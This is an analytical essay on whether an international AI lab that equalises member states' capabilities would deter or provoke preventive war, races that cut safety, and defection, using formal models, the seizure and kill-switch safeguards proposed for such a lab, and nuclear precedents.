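Fearon's model shows how this could happen even if both states are rational and know each other's strength. Suppose the benefits they divide are worth 1 a year, and each state values next year's benefits at 90% of this year's. The whole stream of benefits is then worth 10. A war would cost each side 1, the same as losing 0.1 every year. The leading state has an 80% chance of winning today, but by next year its rival will have caught up and each will have a 50% chance.

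If the leader attacks now, it can expect 7, which is 80% of 10, minus the cost of 1. If it waits, a war next year would be worth only 4 to it, so its rival could leave it with 0.4 of the benefits every year from then on. Even if the rival gave the leader everything this year, waiting would be worth only 4.6 to the leader, so it attacks.

Both states would be better off with an agreement. If the rising state promised to take only 0.2 of the benefits every year, the leader would get 8 instead of 7, and the rising state would get 2 instead of the 1 it would get from a war today. But after catching up, the rising state could get three times as much by breaking its promise, and nobody could stop it.

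Fearon's general condition for a preventive attack is:

*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *C*(1 − *δ*)²

Here *p*₁ is the rising state's chance of winning now, *p*₂ is its chance next year, *δ* is the value of next year's benefits relative to this year's, and *C* is the harm war would do to the leader. In the example, the left side is 0.25 and the right side is 0.01. The prospect of a more destructive war might not deter the leader. If *C* were 5 instead of 1, the leader would still attack now, because its rival could use the leader's greater fear of war next year to demand everything.

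Fearon emphasises that a declining state can choose to fight without expecting an attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. Members of a shared lab could therefore sincerely promise never to use AI against one another and still not reassure the leading member, which might be more worried about losing disputes over trade, borders or alliances.

The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian military power, partly because a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans and threaten the stability of Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Germany would have had little reason to trust that promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon does not think this fear alone caused the First World War, since German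 leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but the fear probably made them more willing to risk war.

A shift in AI capabilities could be much faster than Russia's rearmament. *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War?* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of war before any state develops it, mainly because of the commitment problem. A state that expected its rival to get superintelligence next year would have little reason to trust the rival's promises about the year after.

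Closing the gap slowly would reduce the incentive to attack. In the example, the rising state's chance of winning could go from 20% to about 23% in the first year without making an attack worthwhile. If it kept rising as fast as Fearon's condition allowed, it would reach 50% after seven years. But the rising state would have to leave nearly all the benefits to the leader until then, and it might not be willing to wait that long. A lab might also find it hard to plan such a schedule because the technology could change completely in that time.

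Unlike Germany in 1914, the leading member of a lab can refuse to share. If a parity plan threatened its position, the United States would be much more likely to stay out of the lab, or leave it, than to bomb the other members. Countries outside the lab would have no such choice. If the lab raised South Korea's military capability to the American level, North Korea would face a sudden shift in power that it could not veto. A parity lab could therefore be safe for relations among its members but dangerous for their relations with other countries.

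Fearon suggests that a rising state can reduce the danger by giving up some of the sources of its new strength or letting its rival make a matching gain. European powers used to do this when one of them acquired territory, and called it compensation. A member that received the lab's best model could similarly accept a limit on its own chips, or give the leader guaranteed access to its chip-making machines. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI itself might help states make binding commitments. That would address the problem directly, but states would need to trust the AGI first, and the dangerous shift might already have happened by then.

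A state that is catching up is easier to satisfy than one that is losing its lead. The leader can offer a rising state a larger share of the benefits, and the rising state can trust the offer because it will soon be strong enough to insist on it. The leader can't be sure it will be strong enough later to enforce any promise made to it. A lab could partly avoid this problem by concentrating on capabilities that no member yet has and giving them to all members at the same time. The leader would then give up a chance to get further ahead, which is probably easier to accept than losing an advantage it already has.

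## Whether closely matched states race harder

States that never go to war can still neglect safety as they race each other in AI. Parity could make this worse, because a state with a long lead can be careful and still stay ahead, while a state that is level with its rival may feel that being careful would put it behind. Researchers have tested this idea with formal models since 2013. They have reached different answers, mainly because they make different assumptions about what choices the rivals have and whether the rivals can see and respond to each other's moves.

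### Cutting safety to stay ahead

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were the first to formalize the idea, in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

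A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. If *e* is 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader's safety is *s*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and that is also roughly what winning would then be worth to it. If it stays behind, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking stops being worthwhile when the leader's safety is no higher than:

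*s* = Δ / *e*

The leader chooses this level, or full safety if Δ is larger than *e*. With enmity at its maximum of 1, a lead of 0.5 means a 50% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.2 means an 80% chance. If the top two teams are exactly tied, the winner takes no precautions and disaster is certain. Halving the enmity would cut the risk at a lead of 0.2 from 80% to 60%.

The risk also depends on the number of teams and what they know. The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for teams with maximum enmity whose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2.

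| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Races with more teams are usually closer. The best team leads the second best by an average of 0.67 when there are two teams and 0.33 when there are five. Knowing where teams stand is dangerous because a leader that knows it is only just ahead will cut its precautions, while a team that doesn't know any team's position has to choose a level of safety that makes sense on average.

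*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing to adopt a dangerous military technology. In the model, races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. States that learn a rival's capability compete less if they find they are far apart and more if they find they are close. Members of a successful parity lab would always know they were close, so this knowledge would have only the harmful effect of making them compete more.

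In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know they are exactly level take no precautions if there is any enmity between them, even when a disaster would be much worse for them than a rival's victory. Each can overtake the other with a tiny cut in safety, so both keep cutting until no precautions are left. In later models, states choose between racing and holding back, and two equal states can both hold back if they fear a disaster enough.

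### Two equal countries

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, models two identical countries. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If at least one accelerates, each loses *c* because of the added danger.

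A country whose rival is holding back gains by accelerating if:

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

Suppose the first country gets 10, the second gets 2, and a country that holds back alone has a 30% chance of being first. The left side is then 1.6. If the harm from the danger is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whether or not the other does, but both then end up with 5 instead of the 6 they would have had if both had held back.

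If the cost is 3, the two countries can hold back together, because neither gains by accelerating alone. But they can also get stuck in a race. A country that expects its rival to accelerate will face the danger either way, so holding back only lowers its chance of being first. It would get 1.4 by holding back and 3 by racing. Racing remains the better response to a racing rival however large the cost is, so no amount of danger rules out a race in this model. To avoid one, the countries need some way to convince each other that they are holding back.

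Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, earning money from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Each can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. The threat works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round and the countries earn more from ordinary progress if both hold back than if both race. As AGI gets closer, the countries have fewer future rounds to lose, so the threat weakens. An agreement between equals could therefore be hardest to sustain just before AGI arrives, when it matters most.

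The result depends on the assumption that going first is better than copying a rival's work later. Another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and proliferation, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

The two countries in Abraham and colleagues' model are always identical, so the model shows that equal countries may race but can't show whether unequal ones would race less.

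### Changing the gap

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, vary the gap between two states that must each decide whether to race to superintelligence or pause to make it as safe as possible. A state that pauses can still win. Winning safely is worth 1, and the rest of the model depends on four quantities:

- Δ is the capability gap between the leader and the laggard. It is 0 at parity.
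- *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A state that loses a race that ends safely gets 1 − *W*.
- *C* is the cost of losing control of a superintelligence. Both states pay it, and it can be greater than 1.
- *σ* is uncertainty. The smaller it is, the more reliably the more capable state wins.

If the winner paused, its AI is safe. If it raced, its AI is safe with probability *s*, which Roussel and colleagues set at 0.85 on the basis of expert surveys. When both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is:

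*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/*σ*))

Racing against a state that pauses is worth as much as an extra capability lead of 1 − *s*, or 0.15. With *b* standing for (1 − *s*)/*σ*, the leader prefers to pause when the laggard also pauses if:

*C* ≥ *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − exp(−*b*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1

It prefers to pause even when the laggard races if:

*C* ≥ *sW*/(1 − *s*) × (exp(*b*) − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1

The laggard's two conditions are the same with *P* in place of 1 − *P*. Together they produce four possible situations, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds:

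- **Preemption:** both states race.
- **Trust:** both will pause if each expects the other to, and both will race if not. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma has this form.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the laggard races.
- **Safe Harmony:** both states pause.

If the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and uncertainty is low (*σ* = 0.1), the leader's conditions become *C* ≥ 5.18(1 − *P*) − 1 and *C* ≥ 19.73(1 − *P*) − 1. The table shows the results of the paper's formulas for four sizes of gap. The last four columns show values of *C*.

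| Gap (Δ) | Leader's chance if both make the same choice | Both race | Either both race or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | Never | Above 8.86 |
| 0.1 | 73% | Below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | Never | Above 4.31 |
| 0.2 | 88% | Below 1.35 | Never | 1.35 to 3.56 | Above 3.56 |
| 0.3 | 95% | Never | Never | Below 3.93 | Above 3.93 |

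At parity, a state whose rival pauses can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 82% by racing, but if it wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. Racing is worthwhile in this case only if *C* is below about 1.59. A state whose rival races gains very little by pausing. Its chance of winning falls from 50% to 18%, while the chance of catastrophe falls only from 15% to 12%, because the reckless rival will probably win. Pausing alone is worthwhile only if *C* is above about 8.86.

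A leader with a gap of 0.3 has much less to fear from a laggard that races. It can pause and still win 82% of the time, and pausing cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15% to under 3%, so it pauses whatever the value of *C*. Racing against a leader that pauses raises the laggard's chance of winning from 5% to 18%, so the laggard races as long as *C* is below about 3.93.

Parity thus makes a mutual pause possible at a lower *C* but guarantees it only at a higher one. When *C* is between 1.59 and 3.93, the risk of catastrophe is just under 3% with a gap of 0.3, while at parity it is either zero or 15%. Parity is safer only if the two states trust each other enough to pause at least 82% of the time. When *C* is between 3.93 and 8.86, both states always pause with the gap, but they may still race at parity. If the founders' only aim is to avoid a catastrophe, they would need to be very confident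 that their members trust each other before preferring parity to a clear leader. They might still prefer parity if they feared what the leader would do after winning.

A lab that closed the gap gradually could make things worse before the gap was closed. If *C* is 2, the leader pauses at a gap of 0.3 or 0.2, but both states race at a gap of 0.1. At 0.1, the leader is no longer far enough ahead to be safe from a racing laggard, and the laggard is close enough to have a good chance of overtaking. The two states can pause together only when the gap is nearly gone.

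Reducing what the winner takes has no such drawback. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, a mutual pause between equals becomes possible when *C* reaches 0.81 instead of 1.59, and certain above 5.91 instead of 8.86. If *W* falls to 0.3, equals can pause together at any *C*, and always do above 1.96. A lab could lower *W* without equalising its members' chips or know-how, by promising each of them a share of the benefits whoever made the breakthrough. Greater uncertainty also helps. Doubling *σ* to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds at parity to 0.76 and 2.16.

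These numbers are sensitive to the assumed risk of racing. At 5% instead of 15%, the thresholds at parity would be 2.93 and 5.16. Roussel and colleagues describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but one of the two states always wins in their formulas, so *σ* is better understood as luck. The model also has only one round, in which each state must either pause or race at full risk.

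The right value of *C* is whatever leaders believe it to be. Roussel and colleagues think this value is rising, citing open letters, international summits and American opinion polls. Two of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Public worry is also only weak evidence of what a president would do in a close race.

The United States has a large lead in chips, and its companies have not paused. One reason may be that its lead in AI models is only a few months. Another is that the companies are closely matched with one another, which a two-state model of the race leaves out. Abraham and colleagues mention that Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race. Google would still have American competitors if China stopped.

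Laggards may also be more careful than this model suggests. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. A lab that helped such a state catch up could give it a reason to take risks it would otherwise avoid.

### Waiting for a rival to catch up

Equality looks better in a model where competitors can keep adjusting their speed. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can each develop AI at any speed from 0 to 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays behind safety research. Once it gets ahead, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at any time. The hazard is the chance of disaster per unit of time.

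Each firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate *α* and shrink with its rival's at a rate *β*. The firms can race, which means developing at full speed, or they can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research does. If the hazard is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research, two cutoffs determine what happens:

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), two tied firms cannot keep pacing together.
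- Between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, both pacing and racing are stable.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable and racing is not.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Two firms that race side by side increase their profits at a rate of 1, compared with 0.5 if they pace themselves. The extra 0.5 is worth having only if the hazard is below 0.5. If a firm's rival always races, slowing down reduces the firm's profit growth by 1, because the rival won't slow down in return. The firm therefore has reason to keep racing unless the hazard exceeds 1.

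If one firm is ahead, the stable way of pacing is for the leader to slow down while the follower races to catch up. Suppose the leader is level with safety research and 0.1 ahead of its rival. If it slows to a speed of 0.5, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time, and from then on both keep pace with safety research. The follower's racing is harmless because the danger depends only on the most advanced AI. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, a follower that races may overtake the leader and cause a catastrophe.

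A leader gives up its lead this way only if it expects the follower to slow down after catching up. In an example where the hazard rises as AI gets further ahead of safety research, Fudenberg and Koh calculate that a leader facing a rival that never slows down would get a payoff of 0.3396 by waiting and 0.3448 by racing at once. The leader would also refuse to wait if AI were already far ahead of safety research, because the pause would have to last too long.

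This model is the most encouraging for a parity lab. It suggests that a leading member could let the others catch up without making AI more dangerous, and that the members could then hold back together. But they could also race together when the hazard is between the two cutoffs. A lab could lower both cutoffs by speeding up safety research. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4.

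Fudenberg and Koh study firms that maximise profits, though they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. A government should care about its citizens' lives as well as money, which would make pacing easier. It may also care more than a firm does about its strength relative to its rival. If *β* rose from 1 to 1.5, the lower cutoff would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, because the other side's progress would cancel most of what each side gained by racing. The upper cutoff would stay at 1. Fierce rivals would therefore have more reason to agree to hold back, but just as much reason to race if they expected the other side to race. Governments that face an election every few years may also be impatient, and Fudenberg and Koh find that patience generally favours pacing.

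Parity can make disaster more likely in Fudenberg and Koh's other 2026 model, *Racing to Ruin*. In this model, a firm that stops developing can never start again, and the danger grows as the technology advances. A small improvement wins the most business when two firms are splitting the market evenly, so a firm with a close rival has more reason to continue. With parameters taken from the paper's charts, a firm whose rival never got started would stop after 1.9 units of time, by which point the chance of disaster would be 44%. Two evenly matched firms could continue for 3.5 units and reach a 78% chance of disaster.

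### Detection lag

Firms can hold back together only if each will notice when the other starts racing. The delay before they notice is the detection lag. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a company keeps a new model hidden for a fixed time, and rivals learn of it only when it is released. A firm that secretly races during this time gains a lead of (1 − *g*) times the lag. Its rival can then race too, but can't undo the lead.

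How long a lag the firms can tolerate depends on the hazard. Take the earlier values of *α*, *β* and *g*, the discount rate of 3 that Fudenberg and Koh use in their examples, and a time scale on which a racing firm's own progress doubles its profits every year. Their formula then gives these limits:

| Hazard | Longest lag at which firms can keep pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | They cannot pace at any lag |
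| 0.6 | About 3 months |
| 0.8 | About 12 months |
| 0.9 | About 21 months |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

This discount rate means the firms are very impatient. If it were 1.5, the limit at a hazard of 0.8 would be more than two years. Racing together remains a stable outcome at every lag, so quick detection makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag by letting outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, track models inside a company before release.

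In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. Until it learns this, it keeps improving and the danger continues for both. If the delay is usually too long, neither firm gains by stopping first, and both may continue until disaster. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but thought such a pause would be very hard to enforce.

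Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival would race no matter what. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, but when it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either stop at once or race to the end, and a small improvement in transparency can do harm. Each firm loses less by waiting to see whether the other stops, so neither wants to stop first. A larger improvement makes stopping first attractive again.

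These results concern a different kind of information from the kind Armstrong and colleagues found to make races more dangerous, so the findings need not conflict. Learning how capable a rival is can reveal that the race is close, while learning what a rival is doing lets each side reward restraint and respond to cheating. A lab's founders might therefore want frequent reports on whether members were training large models but be less eager to publish a ranking of their capabilities. In practice, it would be hard to provide the reports without also revealing capabilities, because engineers who know what a rival is training can usually guess how good it is.

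### When the rivals share a lab

If the members stop training frontier models at home, they no longer race one another to build them. In the earlier example with five teams that know each other's capabilities, merging four into one lab would leave two teams and cut the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%, assuming the lab was no more capable on average than the teams it replaced.

But a lab might be much more capable than any of its members, which could put it in a close race with an outsider. If an outside power leads the most capable member by 0.8 and enmity is 1, the formula of Armstrong and colleagues gives a 20% chance of disaster. If the members pooled their researchers and chips and cut the lead to 0.1, the chance would rise to 90%. It would fall again if the lab moved well ahead. By this reasoning, Forethought's aim of putting its project decisively ahead of competitors is safer than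 drawing level with them, although the project might have to pass through a close race, the most dangerous stage, to get there.

A lab may do more harm if its members keep their own frontier programmes. Giving every member the same model weights and training methods would narrow the gaps between those programmes, and could replace one clear leader with several close competitors. The members would then depend on the lab to make them less hostile to each other, reduce what the winner could take, or show each member what the others were doing.

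Members' engineers could see what the lab was training but might not see another member's secret project. Measures against that kind of cheating would have to extend beyond the lab. The lab would shorten the detection lag most for members that had moved all their advanced work into it.

A breakdown of the agreement is also more worrying in these models than in the argument for parity as insurance. If the lab collapsed, equal members would be hard to dominate, but they would be evenly matched teams with good information about one another and new reasons for distrust. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this is the most dangerous kind of race. Members that had only equal access, and needed the lab's servers to run its AI models, would take longer to start racing but would have less protection against whichever member controlled the servers.

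### Competing in how they use AI

Members with identical models and equal numbers of chips could still compete by giving AI more work and checking that work less. Suppose two members each run 100,000 copies, and each copy makes 100 decisions a day about loans, factory orders or military supplies. One member requires an official to approve every decision. Its 50,000 officials can each check 40 a day, so it can use 2 million of the 10 million decisions. The other member uses all 10 million unchecked and gets five times as much work from the same AI. If one decision in a thousand is harmful, the second member also acts on 10,000 harmful decisions a day.

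*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) explains why the gap between what AI can do and what people can check may grow. Automation gets cheaper as compute and accumulated knowledge increase, but checking depends on human time and experience. Companies that deploy unchecked systems keep the profits while other people bear much of the risk, so deploying them can be rational for each company but harmful overall. Using one AI to check another may give false confidence, because both can miss the same errors. This would be especially a problem in a lab whose members all used the same model.

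Catalini and colleagues write about markets, but governments could face similar pressure. A country that let AI design factories and run them without waiting for human approval might grow faster than an equally well-equipped neighbour. It could later convert some of those factories to make weapons. In a crisis, a general who had to approve each drone strike would be slower than an automated opponent. A government that needed fewer workers, soldiers and officials might also pay less attention to what its citizens wanted. Countries that tried to prevent this could fall behind even though the lab had given everyone the same AI.

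Parity may even increase this pressure. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team's score is its capability minus its safety, so the least careful team wins when capabilities are equal. But unequal members would not necessarily be more careful. A member with few chips might remove human checks to get more out of its chips, much as the laggard races to catch up in the model of Roussel and colleagues.

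Competition in using AI differs from a race to build superintelligence in that much of the harm from careless use falls on the country responsible. A government whose AI wrecked its own banks or sent supplies to the wrong army base would have good reason to bring back human checks, even if its rivals didn't. The incentive is weaker when the damage crosses borders, as it could with automated weapons, or when it appears only years later.

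A lab could require human approval for certain uses, which it could enforce more easily on its own servers than in a member's data centres. It could also share part of the income from AI among all members, so that a country gained less by automating faster than the rest. Income sharing would do little, however, to reassure military leaders who feared being too slow in a war.

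## Why members might defect, and what could hold them

A shared lab can prevent a race only if the most capable states join it, stay in it and keep its rules. Defection means breaking those rules, openly or secretly, or leaving to pursue a national advantage. Refusing to join at all would do similar damage. The founders therefore have four cases to prepare for:

- The leading state refuses to join.
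- The country that hosts the lab's data centres seizes them.
- A weaker member leaves with the know-how and builds its own programme.
- A member stays in the lab but runs a secret programme at home.

Parity helps with some of these problems and makes others worse. An equal share of the benefits gives a weak member more to lose by cheating, but it gives the leading country less reason to join.

### Getting the leader to join

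Suppose the leading state expects a payoff of 60 from building advanced AI alone, because it has a 60% chance of a success worth 100. A lab shared with two partners would yield 120, twice as much. If the three split this equally, the leader gets 40 and declines to join. If it gets 52%, the share that Forethought would give the United States, it receives about 62 and joins. Its partners then get about 29 each, which is still a large gain if they could expect only 10 each with the leader working alone.

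The leader joins if its share is larger than its payoff from working alone divided by the lab's total yield. In this example that is 60/120, or 50%, so a share of 52% leaves little room for error. If bureaucracy cut the lab's yield from 120 to 115, the leader would get 59.8 and stay out. ITER's delays and cost overruns were far worse than a loss of that size.

The partners could also keep equal access to the AI and pay the leader to accept it. If each gave the leader 11 of its 40, it would again have 62. But money can't fully compensate a government that mainly values being ahead, because equal access would end its lead.

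The partners could offer the United States money, researchers and access to chips. Forethought also expects the best American researchers to be more willing to work for an international project than for a purely national one, and to put up with tighter security there.

The offer of money is less attractive to the United States than it sounds. Members would invest in proportion to their equity, so the United States would pay only $520 billion of a $1 trillion training run, but it would give up 48% of the returns. That is a good bargain only if the other $480 billion is hard to raise or the project is likely to lose money.

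Chips give the partners more influence, because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. But refusing to sell new machines would not switch off chips already in American data centres, so the threat would work much better several years before AGI than several months before.

Forethought says partners could also threaten to ban their citizens from working on American projects, close their markets to American AI, or build a rival programme modelled on Airbus, the European aircraft maker. Some countries could even threaten to attack data centres. An attack is hard to imagine, though, because most of the proposed founders rely on the United States for their defence. A rival programme would start far behind because the partners have few chips.

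Forethought replies that the threats may not need to be very credible, since the United States would keep control of most decisions and so would give up fairly little. In the example, a threat works by lowering what the leader expects to get alone. If losing access to new machines cut the leader's chance of success from 60% to 45%, it would accept any share above 37.5%. It would accept an equal third only if its chance fell below 40%.

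The leader's view of AI matters too. Forethought contrasts a government that expects AI to be about as important as electricity with one that expects an intelligence explosion. It thinks the first case is more likely, but that an international project is more likely in the second, because other countries would be desperate enough to make serious threats. A government that expects an intelligence explosion may also be more confident of winning alone. If it put its chance at 70%, it would want more than 58% of the lab.

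Working alone has its own dangers. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) writes that an AGI project run by the US government would need plans for responding to stolen model weights, threats of military action and an attempt by insiders to seize power. The project would also need a way to use its advantage without resorting to violence, ending other countries' sovereignty or provoking retaliation, which Hastings-Woodhouse thinks may prove impossible. A government that took these problems seriously would expect less than 60 from working alone, but the governments most likely to start such a project are those that rate their chances highly.

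### When the host seizes the lab

A share large enough for the leader to join may be too small to keep it in the lab once the lab succeeds. Before then, the leader's alternative is an uncertain project of its own. Afterwards, it could take a finished system if the lab is on its territory.

Suppose a successful seizure would give the host all 120, while a failed one would leave it with 10. A host that receives 52% expects to gain by trying if its chance of success is above about 48%. If it receives only an equal third, that threshold falls to about 27%. Safeguards therefore have to be stronger when the host's share is smaller, though they don't have to make seizure impossible.

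American officials considered the same problem in 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concluded that inspection could not be the main safeguard if nations controlled their own atomic energy programs. It proposed that a new United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, own and run everything dangerous, including the plants that made material for bombs, and leave the rest to nations and companies.

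The Authority's plants would still have to be located in some country. The committee admitted that a United Nations guard could be "little more than a token" against the host country's army. It therefore proposed to spread the plants and stockpiles among nations so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have similar ones on theirs. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also recommended keeping stockpiles small and, where possible, in a form unsuitable for bombs. After a seizure, a country would need at least a year to make enough weapons to affect a war. The seizure would unmistakably warn other countries, which would have that year to respond.

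The plan also had advantages for the leader, the United States. The committee expected the American monopoly to end within five to twenty years anyway, so the country would be giving up an advantage it could not keep. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* points out that the existing plants would stay on American soil in the meantime. If the plan broke down during the transition, the United States would still be ahead. This made the plan safer for the United States but gave the Soviet Union less reason to trust it. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, which grew out of this one, so nobody found out whether spreading the plants would have worked.

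An AI lab could spread its data centres in the same way. Forethought would place half of the compute in the United States, leaving half for the eight other founders. If they divided theirs equally, each would have 6.25% of the total, an eighth of the American share. If the United States seized its half, the others could match it only by acting together, and that is without counting the chips that American companies own outside the project. A lab with a third of its compute in each of three countries would come closer to the balance that the committee wanted in 1946.

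AI also lacks the year's delay, because a host that seized a data centre with a working model inside could use the model the same day. Spreading the chips is therefore not enough, and the lab must also stop the host from using the weights.

### Splitting the weights and switching off the chips

If the lab split its encrypted weights among nine founders, as Forethought proposes, a host that seized the stored files would have only one of the six parts it needed. Any four founders could stop the rest from decrypting the weights. Cryptographers can already divide a key this way.

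Encryption protects a model's weights well in storage but less well in use. To run the model, chips have to decrypt the weights, at least internally, and a host with its own engineers in the building could try to copy them then. Chips that decrypt data only internally would make copying harder, but a government could spend months taking them apart.

Another weakness of the plan is that the companies Forethought suggests as developers are all based in the United States or run by a parent company there. Even if the encryption held, those companies' engineers would know how the lab had trained its model, and a government that controlled enough chips could order them to train another. Splitting the weights would therefore only delay the host, perhaps by months.

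Off-switches act on the chips instead. The MAGIC proposal, set out in *Taking control* (2023), includes a kill switch that could quickly halt development or withdraw a model in an emergency. That switch is mainly meant for dangerous AI, while the switches in Forethought's plan are also meant to stop a government that has seized the data centres.

A switch that any member can use alone is a strong defence against seizure, but it makes the lab fragile. If each of nine founders has a 1% chance every year of shutting the lab down, by mistake or to win an unrelated argument, the chance that at least one does so is about 8.6% a year. If three had to act together, and their mistakes were independent, the chance would be less than one in 10,000 a year. In a real crisis their decisions would not be independent, since several governments might believe the same false report.

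Shutdown by a minority vote is a reasonable compromise. If any three of the nine founders can stop the lab, a host has to win over six of the other eight before it can safely seize anything, compared with only four if stopping the lab takes five votes. The lab could also require different numbers of votes for different actions, such as three for a pause of a few days and six for destroying the chips.

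The founders would have to count votes on a shutdown by country, not by equity. The eight smaller founders hold 15% of the equity in Forethought's plan, so if a shutdown required 30% of the equity, they could not order one together without support from countries that joined later.

The switches also have to work after a host seizes a site. A host with physical control could cut the site's outside connections, so an off-switch that waits for a signal would fail. Chips that stop working unless the other members regularly renew their permission would be safer. The host could then keep them running only by breaking their security, and the other members would have some time to respond. But a cyberattack or a broken cable could also block the renewals and stop the lab when no member intended it.

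Even if every chip in the lab stopped working, the United States would still have its companies' data centres, while New Zealand would have almost nothing. The smaller members might therefore hesitate to shut the chips off.

### When cheating pays

A member that cheats takes a gamble. Let *G* be its gain if nobody discovers the cheating in time, *L* its loss if the others do, and *d* the probability that they do. Cheating pays on average if (1 − *d*) × *G* is greater than *d* × *L*, or in other words if:

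*d* < *G* / (*G* + *L*)

Suppose *L* is 30, as it is for the weaker members in the earlier example, who get 40 from an equal split and would have 10 after expulsion. If *G* is 10, the lab can deter cheating by catching at least 25% of it. If *G* is 50, the lab has to catch at least 62.5%.

Equal know-how can raise *G*. A member with access only to the lab's models may gain little from a hidden data centre, because it doesn't know how to train a better model. A member whose engineers have learned the lab's methods could use the same chips to build a leading programme. If this raised *G* from 10 to 50, the lab would have to catch cheats two and a half times as often, or raise the loss from 30 to 150.

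Know-how can also lower *G* if every member has it. A member gains most from cheating when the others would take years to catch up, and members that all know how to build frontier AI could respond much faster. This protects the lab when AI is improving slowly, but it helps less if a secret lead of a few months could become decisive.

Equal benefits raise *L*, at least for the weaker members. The table continues the example and shows the probability of detection needed to deter each kind of member. It assumes that a member caught defecting loses its share of the lab and goes back to what it could expect alone.

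| Member | Loss if expelled | Detection needed if the gain is 10 | Detection needed if the gain is 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker member, equal split | 30 | 25% | 62.5% |
| Weaker member, leader takes 52% | 18.8 | 35% | 73% |
| Leader, with 52% | 2.4 | 81% | 95% |

The leading member is the hardest to deter from defecting. Its share is only just large enough to make joining worthwhile, so it loses almost nothing if the others expel it. The lab could offer it more, but this would leave less for the weaker members and give them more reason to cheat. Otherwise, the other members would need a harsher penalty than expulsion, such as cutting off the leader's supply of chip-making machines.

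The kind of benefit matters as much as the amount. A member that defects can lose next year's income or its access to the lab's servers, but it can keep any model weights it already has. Giving members weights therefore raises *G* without adding much to *L*. Annual payments and remote access raise *L* without adding much to *G*, which is a reason to equalise those first.

### URENCO and the Khan leak

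Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany shared dangerous know-how through URENCO, a company they set up in 1971 to enrich uranium. Its centrifuges can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs. According to *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), an expert group's report for the International Atomic Energy Agency, the arrangement gave every member equal access to advances in centrifuge technology.

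Through the late 1970s and the 1980s, URENCO worked as three national companies, each of which could design, make and run centrifuges, so any member could have left with everything it needed to enrich uranium on its own. Neither West Germany nor the Netherlands used the technology to make a bomb, but both were US allies and had signed a treaty not to build one, so it is hard to know how much credit URENCO deserves.

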